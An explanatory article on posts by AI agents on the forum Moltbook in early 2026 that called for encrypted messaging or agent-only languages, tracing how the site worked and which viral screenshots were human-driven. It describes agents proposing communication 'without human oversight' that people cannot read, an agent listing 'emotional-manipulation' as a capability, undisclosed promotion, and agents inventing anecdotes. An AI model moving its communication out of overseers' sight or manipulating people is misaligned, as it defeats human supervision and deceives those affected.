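# Posts by AI agents on Moltbook calling for private channels, early 2026

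## How Moltbook worked and how a post came to be written

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can send emails, edit files or publish posts as well as answer questions. Matt Schlicht, an American technology entrepreneur, launched the site on 28 January 2026 with the rule that only agents could post and humans could only watch. Within days, screenshots spread on social media of posts in which agents called for encrypted messaging or for a language that humans could not read. Some observers concluded that people had written, ordered or invented those posts. Others thought the models were imitating familiar text, and still others took the posts as a warning regardless of who wrote them. Judging between these views requires knowing how the site worked, because posts produced in quite different ways could look the same.

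### The site and its growth

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts" and comment and vote on one another's posts. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that Schlicht's own agent, which he named Clawd Clawderberg, built the site on his instructions, and that he wanted to give the agent something more ambitious to do than manage his to-do list and email. Schlicht runs Octane AI, which sells shopping assistants and similar agents to online stores.

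The site grew quickly. Lichtenberg reports more than 10,000 agents in the first two days. The programmer Simon Willison captured the front page on 30 January, when it showed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments. His article, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), also gives the clearest early account of how an agent joined. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, a statistical study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports over 150,000 registrations within 72 hours and nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. (Li dates the launch to the 28th in one place and the 27th in another. Lichtenberg dates it to a Wednesday, which fits the 28th.) The Decoder twice corrected the number of agents in the opening lines of its article *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone where AI agents discuss cybersecurity*, from 35,000 to 150,000 and then to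 1,146,946.

All of these agent counts are registrations, and one person could register any number of agents with a simple automated loop. When the site claimed 1.5 million agents, the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or 88 agents per owner, as Li reports. Li collected the public posts of the first two weeks and a sample of the comments, and found only 55,932 distinct authors, of whom 82% had posted fewer than five times. By the time of its sale in March, the site claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, whereas Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents across over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook for an undisclosed price, and Schlicht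 and his co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*.

### From installing the software to a first post

Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It had three names in the week that Moltbook opened. Steinberger dropped "Clawdbot" on 27 January after Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a trademark complaint. He then used "Moltbot", the source of the "Molt" in Moltbook, for three days before settling on OpenClaw.

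An agent's operator is the person who sets it up, owns its account and can instruct it. The operator installs OpenClaw on a computer, connects it to a language model such as Claude, and then talks to the agent through an ordinary messaging app. OpenClaw gives the model access to the operator's files, email and web browser.

The operator can also give the agent a character. OpenClaw keeps a folder of plain text files and loads several of them into the model's input at the start of every session. One of them, SOUL.md, contains the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, according to *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation from spring 2026. Another file records who the operator is, and others serve as the agent's memory. The OpenClaw guide to SOUL.md recommends filling it with opinions, humour and a chosen degree of bluntness. It includes text for operators to paste in, which begins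 by telling the agent that it now has strong opinions and should stop hedging. Michigan Public (2026) mentions operators prompting their agents to act calmly or aggressively. An agent could therefore be inclined towards provocation before it reached Moltbook, even if nobody had asked it for any particular post.

To have an agent join Moltbook, its operator sent it one message with a link to SKILL.md, a file on Moltbook's server. (In OpenClaw, a "skill" is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a new task.) The agent read the file, saved it along with companion files on scheduling and messaging, and registered an account. It then sent its operator a claim link, and the operator posted a tweet to prove ownership. The tweet linked the agent to an X account but did not show that a language model would write the posts under the agent's name.

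SKILL.md also included suggestions for what to write about. Li quotes three: sharing something the agent had helped its human with that day, asking for advice on a tricky problem, and starting a discussion about "AI/agent life". None mentions secrecy, but the third invites agents to write about their own condition, and an agent that did so was following the site's instructions even if its operator had not told it to. The measured effect of SKILL.md depends on the search method. Li's pattern search matched only 2.46% of posts to the suggestions, and more than half of those were about AI life. The phrase "my human", which Li also traces to SKILL.md, appeared in 17.2% of the material from before the site's first shutdown.

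Agents returned to Moltbook without a new order because of a mechanism called the heartbeat. At fixed intervals, OpenClaw wakes the model and has it read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing on the list needs attention, the model returns a stock acknowledgement, which the software normally discards. SKILL.md instructed each new agent to add Moltbook to this checklist. When the item came due, the agent fetched further instructions from moltbook.com, browsed the site, decided whether to post or comment, and went dormant again. Willison warned that whoever controlled moltbook.com, whether its owner or an intruder, could send new instructions to every such agent several times a day.

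Accounts differ on how often agents checked Moltbook. Schlicht said they did so about every 30 minutes. Li gives an interval of four hours or more, which matches the lines of SKILL.md that Willison copied on 30 January, under which the agent was to act if at least four hours had passed since its last Moltbook check. Both figures may be right. In OpenClaw's documentation as it stood online in April 2026, the default heartbeat is 30 minutes (an hour with some Anthropic logins), and individual checklist items can run less often. An agent could then wake every half hour but check Moltbook only every eighth time. This is an inference from the two documents; neither Schlicht nor Li explains the difference, and the default may have been different in January. Operators could also change the interval, limit heartbeats to certain hours of the day, or wake the agent by hand, and Li notes that agents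 could respond immediately when another user mentioned them. Li later used the regularity of these checks to test for human involvement.

An agent posted by sending a request to Moltbook's API, the interface through which other programs exchange data with the site. SKILL.md supplied the short commands for this, which could be run from an ordinary command prompt. The request included the text of the post and the agent's API key, a secret string that identified the account. If the key was valid, Moltbook published the post under the agent's name.

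### How much of a post a person decided

A post proposing that agents find a channel their operators cannot read could come about in several ways. In the simplest case, the operator has told the agent to post whatever it likes, or has said nothing since setting it up, and the agent writes the proposal after reading other agents' posts. The operator may instead have asked for something on privacy between agents and left the argument and wording to the model. Or the operator may have written the proposal and told the agent to publish it word for word. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a widely read early survey of the site, describes this whole range and assumes that all of it was happening at once.

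A person could also post without using the agent. The server checked the key but could not detect whether a person or an agent had written the request, so anyone with an agent's key could type the proposal at a command prompt and send it. Operators could do this with their own agents from the start, and for a time an exposed database let strangers do it with other people's agents. Finally, the post may never have existed. Images of forum pages are easy to fake, and Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, who found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

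There is no sharp line between these cases. An operator who writes a conspiratorial SOUL.md and never touches the agent again has influenced every post without choosing the subject or words of any of them. The posts are not human-written, but the agent is autonomous only in a loose sense.

It is harder to establish how common each case was. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why dictated text cannot account for everything. There were too many comments, arriving too fast, for people to have typed them all, and when the blog's author had his own agent take part, its comments were much like the rest. The second reason is good evidence that a model will produce typical Moltbook material with very little prompting. Neither reason is much help in judging a particular post, especially a famous one, and the same essay warns that a person may have initiated any post that is particularly interesting.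 People who wanted attention had a strong motive to write the striking posts themselves.

### What a reader of the site could see

A visitor saw a post's account name, text, votes and comments, but not the agent's SOUL.md, the private conversation in which its operator might have ordered the post, or whether a heartbeat or a person had triggered it. In the data that Li downloaded, the author field was empty for 39% of comments, so even the account was missing.

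Because of the ownership tweet, readers could often find an agent's operator and ask about a post, though this did not always help. Astral Codex Ten reports that when someone asked the human behind one startling post whether its story was true, he replied that they didn't talk about it and added two laughing emojis. Another agent, Emma, described an incident from the previous year, when OpenClaw was at most a few weeks old, and other agents on the site doubted her. Astral Codex Ten later found an eight-month-old Reddit comment in which a human told the same story and gave the assistant the same name. The story therefore had a source outside Moltbook, but the blog could not determine whether the agent had some record of the incident or its operator had suggested the post.

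### Encryption, agent-only languages and direct messages

The calls for private channels covered different kinds of privacy, which commentators often treated as the same. The most modest is the direct message, which Moltbook already had. It goes to one recipient instead of appearing on the public page, so other users cannot see it. But it passes through the company's server, where the company, or anyone who breaks in, can read it. The exposed database held thousands of direct messages.

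End-to-end encryption prevents the server that carries a message from reading it. Suppose agent A wants to send agent B the message "meet at noon". B has published one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and has kept private a second key, the only one that can unlock it. A's software locks the message with the published key before sending it, so Moltbook stores and passes on a meaningless string of characters. B's software then uses the private key to turn the string back into "meet at noon". Banks and messaging apps use the same technique, and a request for it is not sinister in itself.

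This kind of encryption would have prevented Moltbook and human observers from reading the agents' messages, but would not, on its own, have prevented the operators from doing so. OpenClaw runs on the operator's side and keeps transcripts of the agent's sessions there, so an operator could find A's sentence as it was before the software encrypted it.

An agent-only language would leave messages visible, on a public page or in the operator's own transcripts, but people would not understand them. A simple substitution of letters or symbols would not be enough, because a person with a computer can undo it in moments. Even a richer invented language is vulnerable, because so many agents run on the same few commercial models. An operator can paste the text into another copy of the model and ask for a translation. The language stays private only if that copy cannot translate it or refuses to.

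## What the posts said and how they reached the public

The alarm over private channels came from a handful of posts. According to 9to5Mac, Harlan Stewart looked into what he called the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026), in the American magazine Reason, describes what appear to be the same three: a call for private spaces, a proposal for an agent-only language, and a question about why agents used English at all. Other press reports also mention a post by an agent named Pablo and claims by agents to have built a private service. Much of the reporting relied on screenshots and retyped text, which often lack an account name, a date or both.

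### The call for encrypted messaging

The post that survives most fully is a long proposal for encrypted messages between agents. The economist Alex Tabarrok copied it into *The Bots are Awakening* (2026), a January entry on the blog Marginal Revolution, where it opens with "Our private conversations shouldn't be public infrastructure". The Blaze's *AI chatbots are creating private spaces* (2026) gives the same line as the thread's title, but with "Your" instead of "Our".

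The post begins with the complaint that every meaningful conversation on Moltbook was public. Even direct messages passed through the platform's API, so agents had to "perform for an audience" of their humans, the company and anyone else watching the feed. According to the post, that was fine for introductions and hot takes but not for "the conversations that matter most". It gives the example of an agent named Ely, who could not talk to her "sister" on another computer. It also describes an agent that had to post information for another machine publicly or wait for a human to copy the files, and one that had nowhere to back up its memory except a machine that might crash that night.

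The writer proposed a remedy called ClaudeConnect, an app for end-to-end encrypted messages, and said that "nobody (not the server, not even the humans)" could read what agents wrote there unless the agents chose to share it. According to the post, anyone could inspect the code, which mattered because agents had just been discussing a credential stealer on ClawdHub, a directory of skills. Once the operator had set up a Google login, the agent could use the app alone. The writer also claimed to have held real encrypted conversations through it. The post ends by asking who is interested and what they would talk about if nobody was watching.

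It reads like an advertisement, including its assurance that it is not a pitch. The promise about humans also exceeds what the technology can do, because operators could still read their own agents' transcripts.

Neither Tabarrok nor The Blaze names the account. The most likely candidate is eudaemon_0, one of the best-known agents on the site. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), the blog's second survey of the forum, describes eudaemon_0's "crusade" for encrypted messaging in phrases that match the post, and reports that the agent's human had created its preferred app, Claude Connect. In another post, eudaemon_0 contrasted *ikhlas* with *riya*, Islamic terms for sincerity and for piety put on for show. It had apparently taken them from AI-Noon, an agent whose operator used it for prayer reminders. The app, the phrasing and the dislike of performance are only circumstantial evidence that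 eudaemon_0 wrote the post.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared screenshots of this post or a nearly identical one. In his version, as quoted by Business Today (2026), agents perform for "a public audience", while Tabarrok's copy has "an audience". A retyping error, an edit or a second version of the post could explain the extra "public".

### Proposals for an agent-only language

The proposal for an agent-only language is much harder to document. According to Brown, it opened with the question of whether agents should create a language that only they could understand, "Something that lets us communicate privately without human oversight?"

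Two minor websites describe the proposal in more detail. Triple Testing's *Moltbook and OpenClaw* gives the title as "Proposal: Agent-Only Language for Private Communication?" and the account as MoltBot. According to the site, MoltBot argued that English is inefficient for agents, and that a back channel using structured data or symbols would let them share sensitive debugging information without exposing it. BestHub's *AI Agents Evolve on Moltbook* adds that the proposal listed its own risks, which is more usual in a design proposal than in a conspiracy. The risks it listed were that humans might find the secrecy suspicious, that working with them could become harder, and that discovery could damage trust beyond repair.

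Both sites are weak sources. Triple Testing presents the screenshots as leaks from a beta version, although Moltbook was open to human readers. BestHub claims that several similar posts appeared within five minutes but names none of them. More seriously, Stewart found that one of the three viral screenshots showed a post that did not exist, and Brown's wording suggests that it was the screenshot of the proposal. The evidence for the proposal is that screenshot and other people's descriptions of it.

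The question "Why do we communicate in English at all?" also comes from a screenshot, and Brown gives no account name for it. Triple Testing quotes very similar reasoning from an agent called ClawdJayesh, which wrote that between agents "there's no human listener" and so no need for readability or natural flow. It said symbols, mathematical expressions or something entirely new could replace English. The reason given is economy, and the result would be hard for people to read only because the agents had dropped whatever they did not need themselves. This may well be the same post, though neither article connects the question with the name.

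### Pablo's post and the claims to have built a channel

An agent named Pablo wrote that it had been thinking about "agent-to-agent communication that humans cant read". According to The Blaze, which quotes the post, the purpose was to coordinate without "the overhead of being legible" to observers who didn't need to be involved. The article is undated and says only that Pablo posted on "Friday", but it describes Moltbook as less than a month old. The post could date from 30 January or one of several Fridays in February, so it may have appeared too late to contribute to the first wave of alarm.

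The replies were unenthusiastic. An agent named Lemonade objected that a human with the same tools could decode anything an agent could. This is a good objection to an invented code, but not to end-to-end encryption, which would shut out everyone except the operators. Another agent, Pumpkin, asked whether there was any need to hide, since the conversations on Moltbook were "not secrets". Anyone who saw only a screenshot of Pablo's post would not have seen either reply.

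At least one agent claimed to have already created an encrypted platform out of human view. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* reports the claim but says the site supposedly hosting the platform looked like "nothing". It names neither the agent nor the platform. The Blaze describes a separate announcement by an account called AgentComms, which had launched an "Agent Relay Protocol" that let any agent register, find others and send them direct messages. The parts The Blaze quotes contain no promise of encryption or of keeping humans out, and a YouTuber named Josh signed up easily. He found that the network's founding agent listed "emotional-manipulation" among its capabilities and described itself as an expert in someone called Mark "and his weaknesses". The Blaze could not identify Mark.

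ClaudeConnect is more likely to have carried private conversations. Eudaemon_0 mentioned a "private conversation" with AI-Noon about *ikhlas* (religious sincerity), and Astral Codex Ten guesses that the two agents had used the app. If so, this is the only encrypted exchange between Moltbook agents whose subject is known.

### What the posts asked for, and why

| Post | Account | Request | Reason given | Human oversight |
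|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our [or Your] private conversations shouldn't be public infrastructure" | Probably eudaemon_0 | End-to-end encryption; a space without an audience | Not having to perform; backup; sharing information between machines | No mention of oversight, but an explicit promise that humans could not read the messages |
| "Proposal: Agent-Only Language for Private Communication?" | MoltBot, on weak evidence | A language humans could not read | Efficiency; private debugging | Named directly: "without human oversight" |
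| "Why do we communicate in English at all?" | Possibly ClawdJayesh | Symbols, mathematics or a new notation | Efficiency | None in the known wording |
| Post on communication humans cannot read | Pablo | Unreadable messages, method unspecified | Easier coordination | No mention of oversight, but a wish to leave observers out |
| "Agent Relay Protocol" | AgentComms | Nothing; it offered direct messages | Helping agents find one another | None in the known wording |

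Only the proposal for an agent-only language explicitly mentions oversight, and it is probably the post that Stewart could not find on Moltbook. The other reasons are ones that a programmer or an ordinary forum user might give, so the well-documented posts are poor evidence of a wish to escape control. A channel that people cannot read would still hinder supervision, even if the agents wanted it only for debugging.

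### "The humans are screenshotting us"

Agents soon learned that people were sharing their posts, and eudaemon_0 responded with a post called "The humans are screenshotting us". In it, eudaemon_0 denied that the agents were hiding and said that its human read everything it wrote. The Decoder describes the post as popular and says it argued that agents were building infrastructure together with their human partners. The Common Reader's *Moltbook* reports the ending, in which eudaemon_0 told other agents to "Keep building" and promised that the humans would catch up.

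The reply does not fit easily with the advertisement for ClaudeConnect, which promised that "not even the humans" could read encrypted messages. If eudaemon_0's operator read everything it wrote, that promise was false for the agent most closely associated with the app. The two could be reconciled if the app was meant to keep out strangers and the platform, and the line about humans was sales talk. The reply is weak evidence about what agents in general intended, because it came from the account promoting the app, and the operator who had made the app had the most to gain from calming the public.

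Without the times of the original posts, it is also unclear whether the reply came first and prompted the other posts, or came after them. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* puts the complaint about screenshots first, "leading other agents to propose" the agent-only language. Gizmodo likewise treats the interest in encryption as a response to being watched. But eudaemon_0 was answering a suspicion that agents were hiding something, which suggests that people on X had already seen posts about secrecy.

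### From Moltbook to the news, 28 January to 3 February

The posts about secrecy that alarmed people became famous through screenshots, though they were not the highest ranked on the site. When Astral Codex Ten compiled its first survey, the most upvoted post described a routine coding task, and the second was a complaint in Chinese about losing memories when the software compresses them. The Decoder looked at a different time and found that the top post was a warning that agents were installing skills without reading the code.

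The main steps can be dated as follows.

- Wednesday 28 January: Moltbook opens.
- Friday 30 January: screenshots are already common enough on X for the journalist Joe Weisenthal to joke that every one he has seen is more like Reddit than Reddit itself. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that agents are requesting end-to-end encryption for channels humans cannot observe. It names the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have voiced concern, and allows that some of the more extreme posts might be "elaborate human trolling".
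- 30 or 31 January: Gizmodo publishes its article, which already quotes Karpathy's excited reaction. The article is undated, but its count of 37,642 agents falls between Willison's figure for the 30th and the far higher ones of the next day.
- Saturday 31 January: Fortune (2026) quotes the promise that "not even the humans" could read the messages and says that the post has raised fears of agents conspiring to go rogue. It also warns that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts.
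- Sunday 1 February: Moltbook goes offline after a security breach. (Li also gives 31 January, but the 44-hour closure that he reports, counted back from the restart, fits the 1st better.)
- Monday 2 February: Brown's article and Astral Codex Ten's second survey appear, both doubtful about the alarming posts. Platformer's column, apparently from the same day, reports that several posts about private communication seem to have been promoting commercial services.
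- Tuesday 3 February: Moltbook restarts, and Fortune publishes a second article disputing the more frightening interpretations.

The encryption post therefore existed by 31 January, and probably by the 30th. The proposal for an agent-only language was circulating by 2 February, when Brown quoted it. BestHub's article suggests an earlier date, since it says Moltbook had 140,000 agents after 48 hours, but that is too imprecise to establish the exact day.

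Doubts about the posts spread almost as fast as the screenshots. On 31 January, an X user, Philip Whitehouse, described the site as humans pretending to be language models pretending to be humans. If Li's dates are right, Moltbook was offline on 2 February, when much of the sceptical writing came out, so readers would have had trouble looking up the famous posts that day.

### The headlines and the articles under them

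Brown quotes the New York Post's headline as "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall". Other outlets used milder wording, but several still ran headlines that overstated what was in their articles.

The Blaze's full headline said that chatbots "are creating private spaces" where their humans could not see what they discussed. The article, however, called the attempts to avoid observation "unsuccessful", reported that a human had joined the relay network, and said it was unclear whether the agents could communicate covertly at all. Triple Testing's title said agents were conspiring "in Their Own Language", but its text described them discussing, in English, whether they should have one. Gizmodo's more playful headline ended by saying that the agents "Would Like a Little Privacy", while the article stressed that users had to sign their agents up and that the bots were "performing autonomy" and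 a desire for more of it.

The Independent and Fortune ran the same Associated Press story on Moltbook's weak security under headlines that set different expectations. The Independent's headline, *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*, emphasized doubt. Fortune (2026), which published the story on 6 February, put a plot to overthrow humans in its headline.

Newspapers had told a similar story before. On 3 February, Fortune (2026) recalled a 2017 Facebook experiment in which chatbots learning to negotiate drifted into a private language. The researchers adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the work continued. But one business publication called the episode a "creepy preview of our potential future", and many reports suggested that Facebook had shut the experiment down out of fear. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers,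 told Fortune that he saw clear parallels between the reaction to his chatbots and the reaction to Moltbook.

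## The view that people wrote, ordered or invented the posts

On 31 January, Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote on X that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake". He had looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI uprising* quotes him as saying that two "were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and the third showed "a post that doesn't exist".

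This check is the main evidence for the view that people were behind the alarming posts. On this view, a person typed the words, told an agent to write them, or faked an image of a post that no agent had made, so the posts are not evidence of what agents do when left alone.

Stewart had no obvious reason to play the posts down. MIRI, an institute that exists to warn people about AI, had more to gain from the scare than from debunking it. *Welcome to Moltbook*, a long survey of the reaction on the forum LessWrong, mentions an accusation that MIRI was minimising the affair for Anthropic's sake, and dismisses it as bizarre.

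### Which screenshot was which

Brown describes all three screenshots (the call for private spaces, the proposal for an agent-only language and the question about English), but her article makes it hard to tell which of Stewart's findings applies to which post. She says the post missing from Moltbook was "the one proposing private communication", and that a bot "owned by a guy who is marketing an AI-to-AI messaging app" posted the one suggesting that agents create their own language. Both descriptions fit the proposal for an agent-only language, but that post cannot have been missing from Moltbook and also posted there by a marketer's bot.

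*Welcome to Moltbook* reproduces a message on X in which eudaemon_0 told Andrej Karpathy, "I'm the agent who wrote that post about E2E encryption", and named its human as @calco_io. The call for private spaces was therefore a real post, and eudaemon_0, the account its wording already pointed to, said it had written it.

The same survey reproduces an alarmed X post about agents proposing an "agent-only language", with at least two images attached. According to a follow-up message, the agent in the second image belongs to @wjayesh and had asked a question because it wanted a more efficient language. This fits both the question about English and the name ClawdJayesh, the agent known to have argued that agents did not need human-readable prose. That leaves the proposal for an agent-only language as the post that Stewart could not find.

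| Screenshot | Stewart's finding | Agent and operator | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for private spaces and encrypted messaging | Linked to an account marketing a messaging app | eudaemon_0, operated by @calco_io | ClaudeConnect |
| "Why do we communicate in English at all?" | Probably the other post linked to a marketer | Probably ClawdJayesh, operated by @wjayesh | An AI-to-AI messaging app that the reports do not name |
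| Proposal for an agent-only language | Probably the post that did not exist | MoltBot, on weak evidence; operator unknown | None known |

The top row has the strongest support, because Astral Codex Ten also identified eudaemon_0's operator as the app's maker. The post describes ClaudeConnect as open source and mentions no price, so @calco_io was promoting the product but may not have been selling it. The middle row is inferred by elimination. Neither Brown nor Field (2026), in the Verge article *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, names the second marketer, and he may not be @wjayesh.

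The bottom row has a different weakness, because someone who searches for a post afterwards cannot easily tell whether a screenshot was forged or shows a real post that its author has deleted. Stewart wrote that the post "doesn't exist", in the present tense, and gave the result of his search but not his method. Brown turned this into "may have never existed", and Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, wrote that it "didn't actually exist". Forgery is still the likelier explanation, but this is an inference from the fact that nobody appears to have produced a link to the original.

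### The case for human involvement

The encryption post is easy to explain as marketing, since it recommended an app that the account's operator had made. Moltbook was an obvious place to advertise the app, because its readers were agents that could install software and whose operators liked experimenting with agents. Yohei, an X user quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook*, wrote at the time that nothing prevented someone from sending in a bot with instructions to discuss encrypted channels, and that this might be "a clever way to promote a tool targeting agents".

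Other operators were using the site in the same way. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that many of the agents calling for technical independence from humans were "trivial shills" for their operators' AI products. One agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one agent seems to have collected the money. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king in a post that received 316,416 upvotes, far more than any other. Alexander concluded that its operator had found a way to fake votes, and linked the stunt to a Shellraiser cryptocurrency then nominally worth $4.35 million.

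Operators who were not selling anything could still want attention. Alexander searched X for people discussing their Moltbook prompts and found three examples, plus an agent that posted about its prompt instead of carrying it out. Most of the prompts were some version of "be crazy" or "go viral", and one asked for something provocative. He cautions that four cases are very few, and that people who disclose their prompts may differ from those who don't. An agent with such a prompt might well write about keeping secrets from humans, and its operator could truthfully deny having mentioned the subject.

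The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes screenshots that the X user @KookCapitalLLC published on Sunday 1 February, in which he directed his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". The screenshots show that an operator could order an alarming post and have it appear under the agent's name. A day earlier, a software engineer, @0xCygaar, had reminded readers that they could tell an agent exactly what to post. He guaranteed that most of the top posts were "just humans pretending to be AI", and said that an agent left to itself produced only "random AI slop". No similar evidence supports his claim about the top posts, which The Daily Dot calls unverifiable.

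People who spread the screenshots could have a financial motive. X shares advertising revenue with some users, so an alarming picture can earn money for someone with no connection to the agent in it. Field reports that after critics accused Karpathy of overhyping Moltbook, he conceded that much of the activity consisted of "explicitly prompted and fake posts/comments" meant to turn attention into that revenue. Platformer lists two other popular fakes, neither about secrecy. In one, an agent appeared to publish its operator's credit card details. The other showed a test meant to keep humans out by requiring the user to click a button 10,000 times in under a second.

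All of this supports the argument in *Welcome to Moltbook* that most of the site was real, but the more viral a post became, the more likely it was to be in some sense fake. Moltbook held thousands of posts, most of them dull, and the public saw a few dozen. People with products, coins or follower counts to promote worked hard to get their posts into that group, while an agent writing on its own schedule had no such help. The private-channel posts were among the most viral, so a reader should have suspected human involvement even before Stewart checked.

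### From owning the account to writing the post

Stewart showed who was behind two accounts, but not who chose the words in their posts. Knowing who was behind an account is weaker evidence of who chose its words than it seems.

If a developer is building a messaging app, his agent probably helps him build it. The agent's files and memory would then contain a lot about encryption, private channels and the failings of public platforms. When a heartbeat prompts the agent to visit Moltbook, and the suggested topics in SKILL.md include its work and its life as an agent, it may write about private messaging without being told to. The developer's business would explain the post's subject as well as an instruction from him would.

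According to Astral Codex Ten, the task of sending prayer reminders was enough to give AI-Noon an Islamic frame of mind, and it offered other agents a religious perspective on questions about memory and identity. Its operator need not have dictated the theology. Alexander interpreted eudaemon_0 in a similar way. He was reassured to learn that the agent's operator had made the app it was promoting, and he called the affair less a story of AI rebellion than one of "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some "direct human puppeteering" as well. If the agent promoted the app without being asked, that is interesting, but it is nearly the opposite of conspiring against its operator.

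Stewart later told Field that people seemed to have written some of the viral posts or "at the very least directed" them. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, he describes the site's content as a mixture of human writing, AI writing and "some kind of middle thing" in which a person's prompt guided the topic. The encryption post could easily belong to this middle category. A model may have written every sentence after its operator asked for something about ClaudeConnect, which would make the post both machine-written and promotional.

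Later accounts dropped these qualifications:

- Stewart wrote that two screenshots "were linked to" people marketing apps.
- 9to5Mac introduced his message by reporting that the widely cited posts "were fake", though its closing comment allowed that people might have prompted bots to write them.
- Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026) relayed a finding by MIT Technology Review that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post Karpathy shared.
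- Esquire India wrote that a software developer making an encrypted messaging platform had "injected" the post.

The last two claims are about who wrote the text, which account ownership cannot establish. MIT Technology Review may have had further evidence, such as an admission by the operator. If it relied only on Stewart's check, its conclusion goes further than the evidence supports.

The other expert in these reports, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly, did not independently confirm the finding. 9to5Mac presents O'Reilly, who exposed security flaws in Moltbook, as agreeing with Stewart. O'Reilly told Field that he suspected people of scripting some of the most viral posts, and that some were "playing on the fears" of a robot takeover. But he had not investigated the question, and he called the human share "close to impossible to measure" because posts reached the site through an interface that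 did not record what had produced them.

### Three screenshots and the rest of the posts

Even if people were behind all three screenshots, the result would not extend to every post about private channels. Stewart took the three that had spread furthest, and posts with a marketer or a forger behind them are more likely to spread. Three out of three would therefore be unsurprising even if such posts were rare on the site as a whole. If he had drawn the posts at random, the same result would be a strong sign that people had ordered or forged much more than one in five of the posts about private channels, because at one in five it would happen less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

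Stewart's result is therefore strong evidence about the scare but only weak evidence about how agents behave. The public reacted to those three screenshots, and if none of them shows an agent raising the subject unprompted, the reaction had a poor basis. Pablo's wish for communication that humans could not read was not among the three, and the known reports do not connect it with any product. Pablo's operator may have prompted it, but Stewart's check gives no reason to think so. Dhruv Batra, the former Facebook researcher, was similarly cautious, telling Kahn that it was "not clear how much prompting is done for the specific posts that are made".

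A false statement in a post does not prove that a person wrote it either. An X user called N8 Programs reported that his agent, which ran on the small model GLM-4.7-Flash, had described a conversation with "its human" that never took place. He guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on Moltbook were untrue. *Welcome to Moltbook* and Brown both quote him. If he is right about his own agent, a model can invent events without anyone asking it to. The ClaudeConnect post's claim of "real encrypted conversations" with other copies of Claude could be true, an advertiser's lie or a model's invention.

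### Whether "fake" is the right word

According to one objection to Stewart's summary, his facts are right but the encryption post was not a fake. The post appeared on Moltbook under an agent's account, and ClaudeConnect was a working tool that agents could use. The agent, according to the objection, was also completely open in the post about working for the app's creator. On this view, the post was an advertisement for a real product by a declared representative, and the private channel it advertised existed regardless of who was behind the post.

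The claim of openness does not match the surviving text. In the copy on Marginal Revolution, the agent presents itself as a satisfied user. It says it has "been using ClaudeConnect", explains what made it trust the app, and assures readers that "this isn't a pitch from someone who read the README" (the introductory file that comes with software), but it never mentions that its operator built the app. The version that Karpathy shared differed by at least one word, so another version may have included a disclosure. The message to Karpathy on X names the operator and describes agents and humans "building infrastructure together", but the text that *Welcome to Moltbook* reproduces does not call him the app's maker. Readers could have found the connection through the ownership tweet, as Stewart presumably did.

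The rest of the objection holds. "Fake" fits a forged screenshot, and it would fit a post that a person typed while posing as an agent, but nobody has shown that this second thing happened here. On the known facts, the encryption post was an advertisement that did not disclose its author's interest. "Fake" fits the question about English even less well, because the known wording promotes nothing and the only commercial element is the business of the agent's owner.

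### What the operators said

Neither operator has given a full public account of how his agent's post came about. The closest is a second-hand report about @wjayesh in the X message that identified him. According to that message, he "didn't prompt it to ask that question", and the agent denied conspiring and claimed to want only a more efficient language. If the report is accurate, no one ordered the agent to ask its question about English. The report does not address whether the question was influenced by a standing instruction, such as a line in SOUL.md telling the agent to be provocative, or by whatever project the agent was working on.

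A user called CalCo, evidently @calco_io, described a different incident on X. He wrote that his agent "got frustrated" when technical trouble locked it out of Moltbook, so it signed in to X and sent a direct message to @MattPRD, Matt Schlicht's account. In the anecdote the agent acts on its own initiative, but this does not establish who decided on the encryption post. It also means that the agent could use X, so the message to Karpathy may be the work of the agent, the operator or both.

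The most suggestive line on the subject is in that message, where Eudaemon_0 wrote that it had reached the top of the leaderboard "by working with my human every step of the way", not by going rogue, and that its human could read every post, tweet and encrypted message. Taken literally, this is an admission of close human involvement, but it was meant to calm people who feared a rebellion, and a model's account of its own history is unreliable, as the invented conversation shows.

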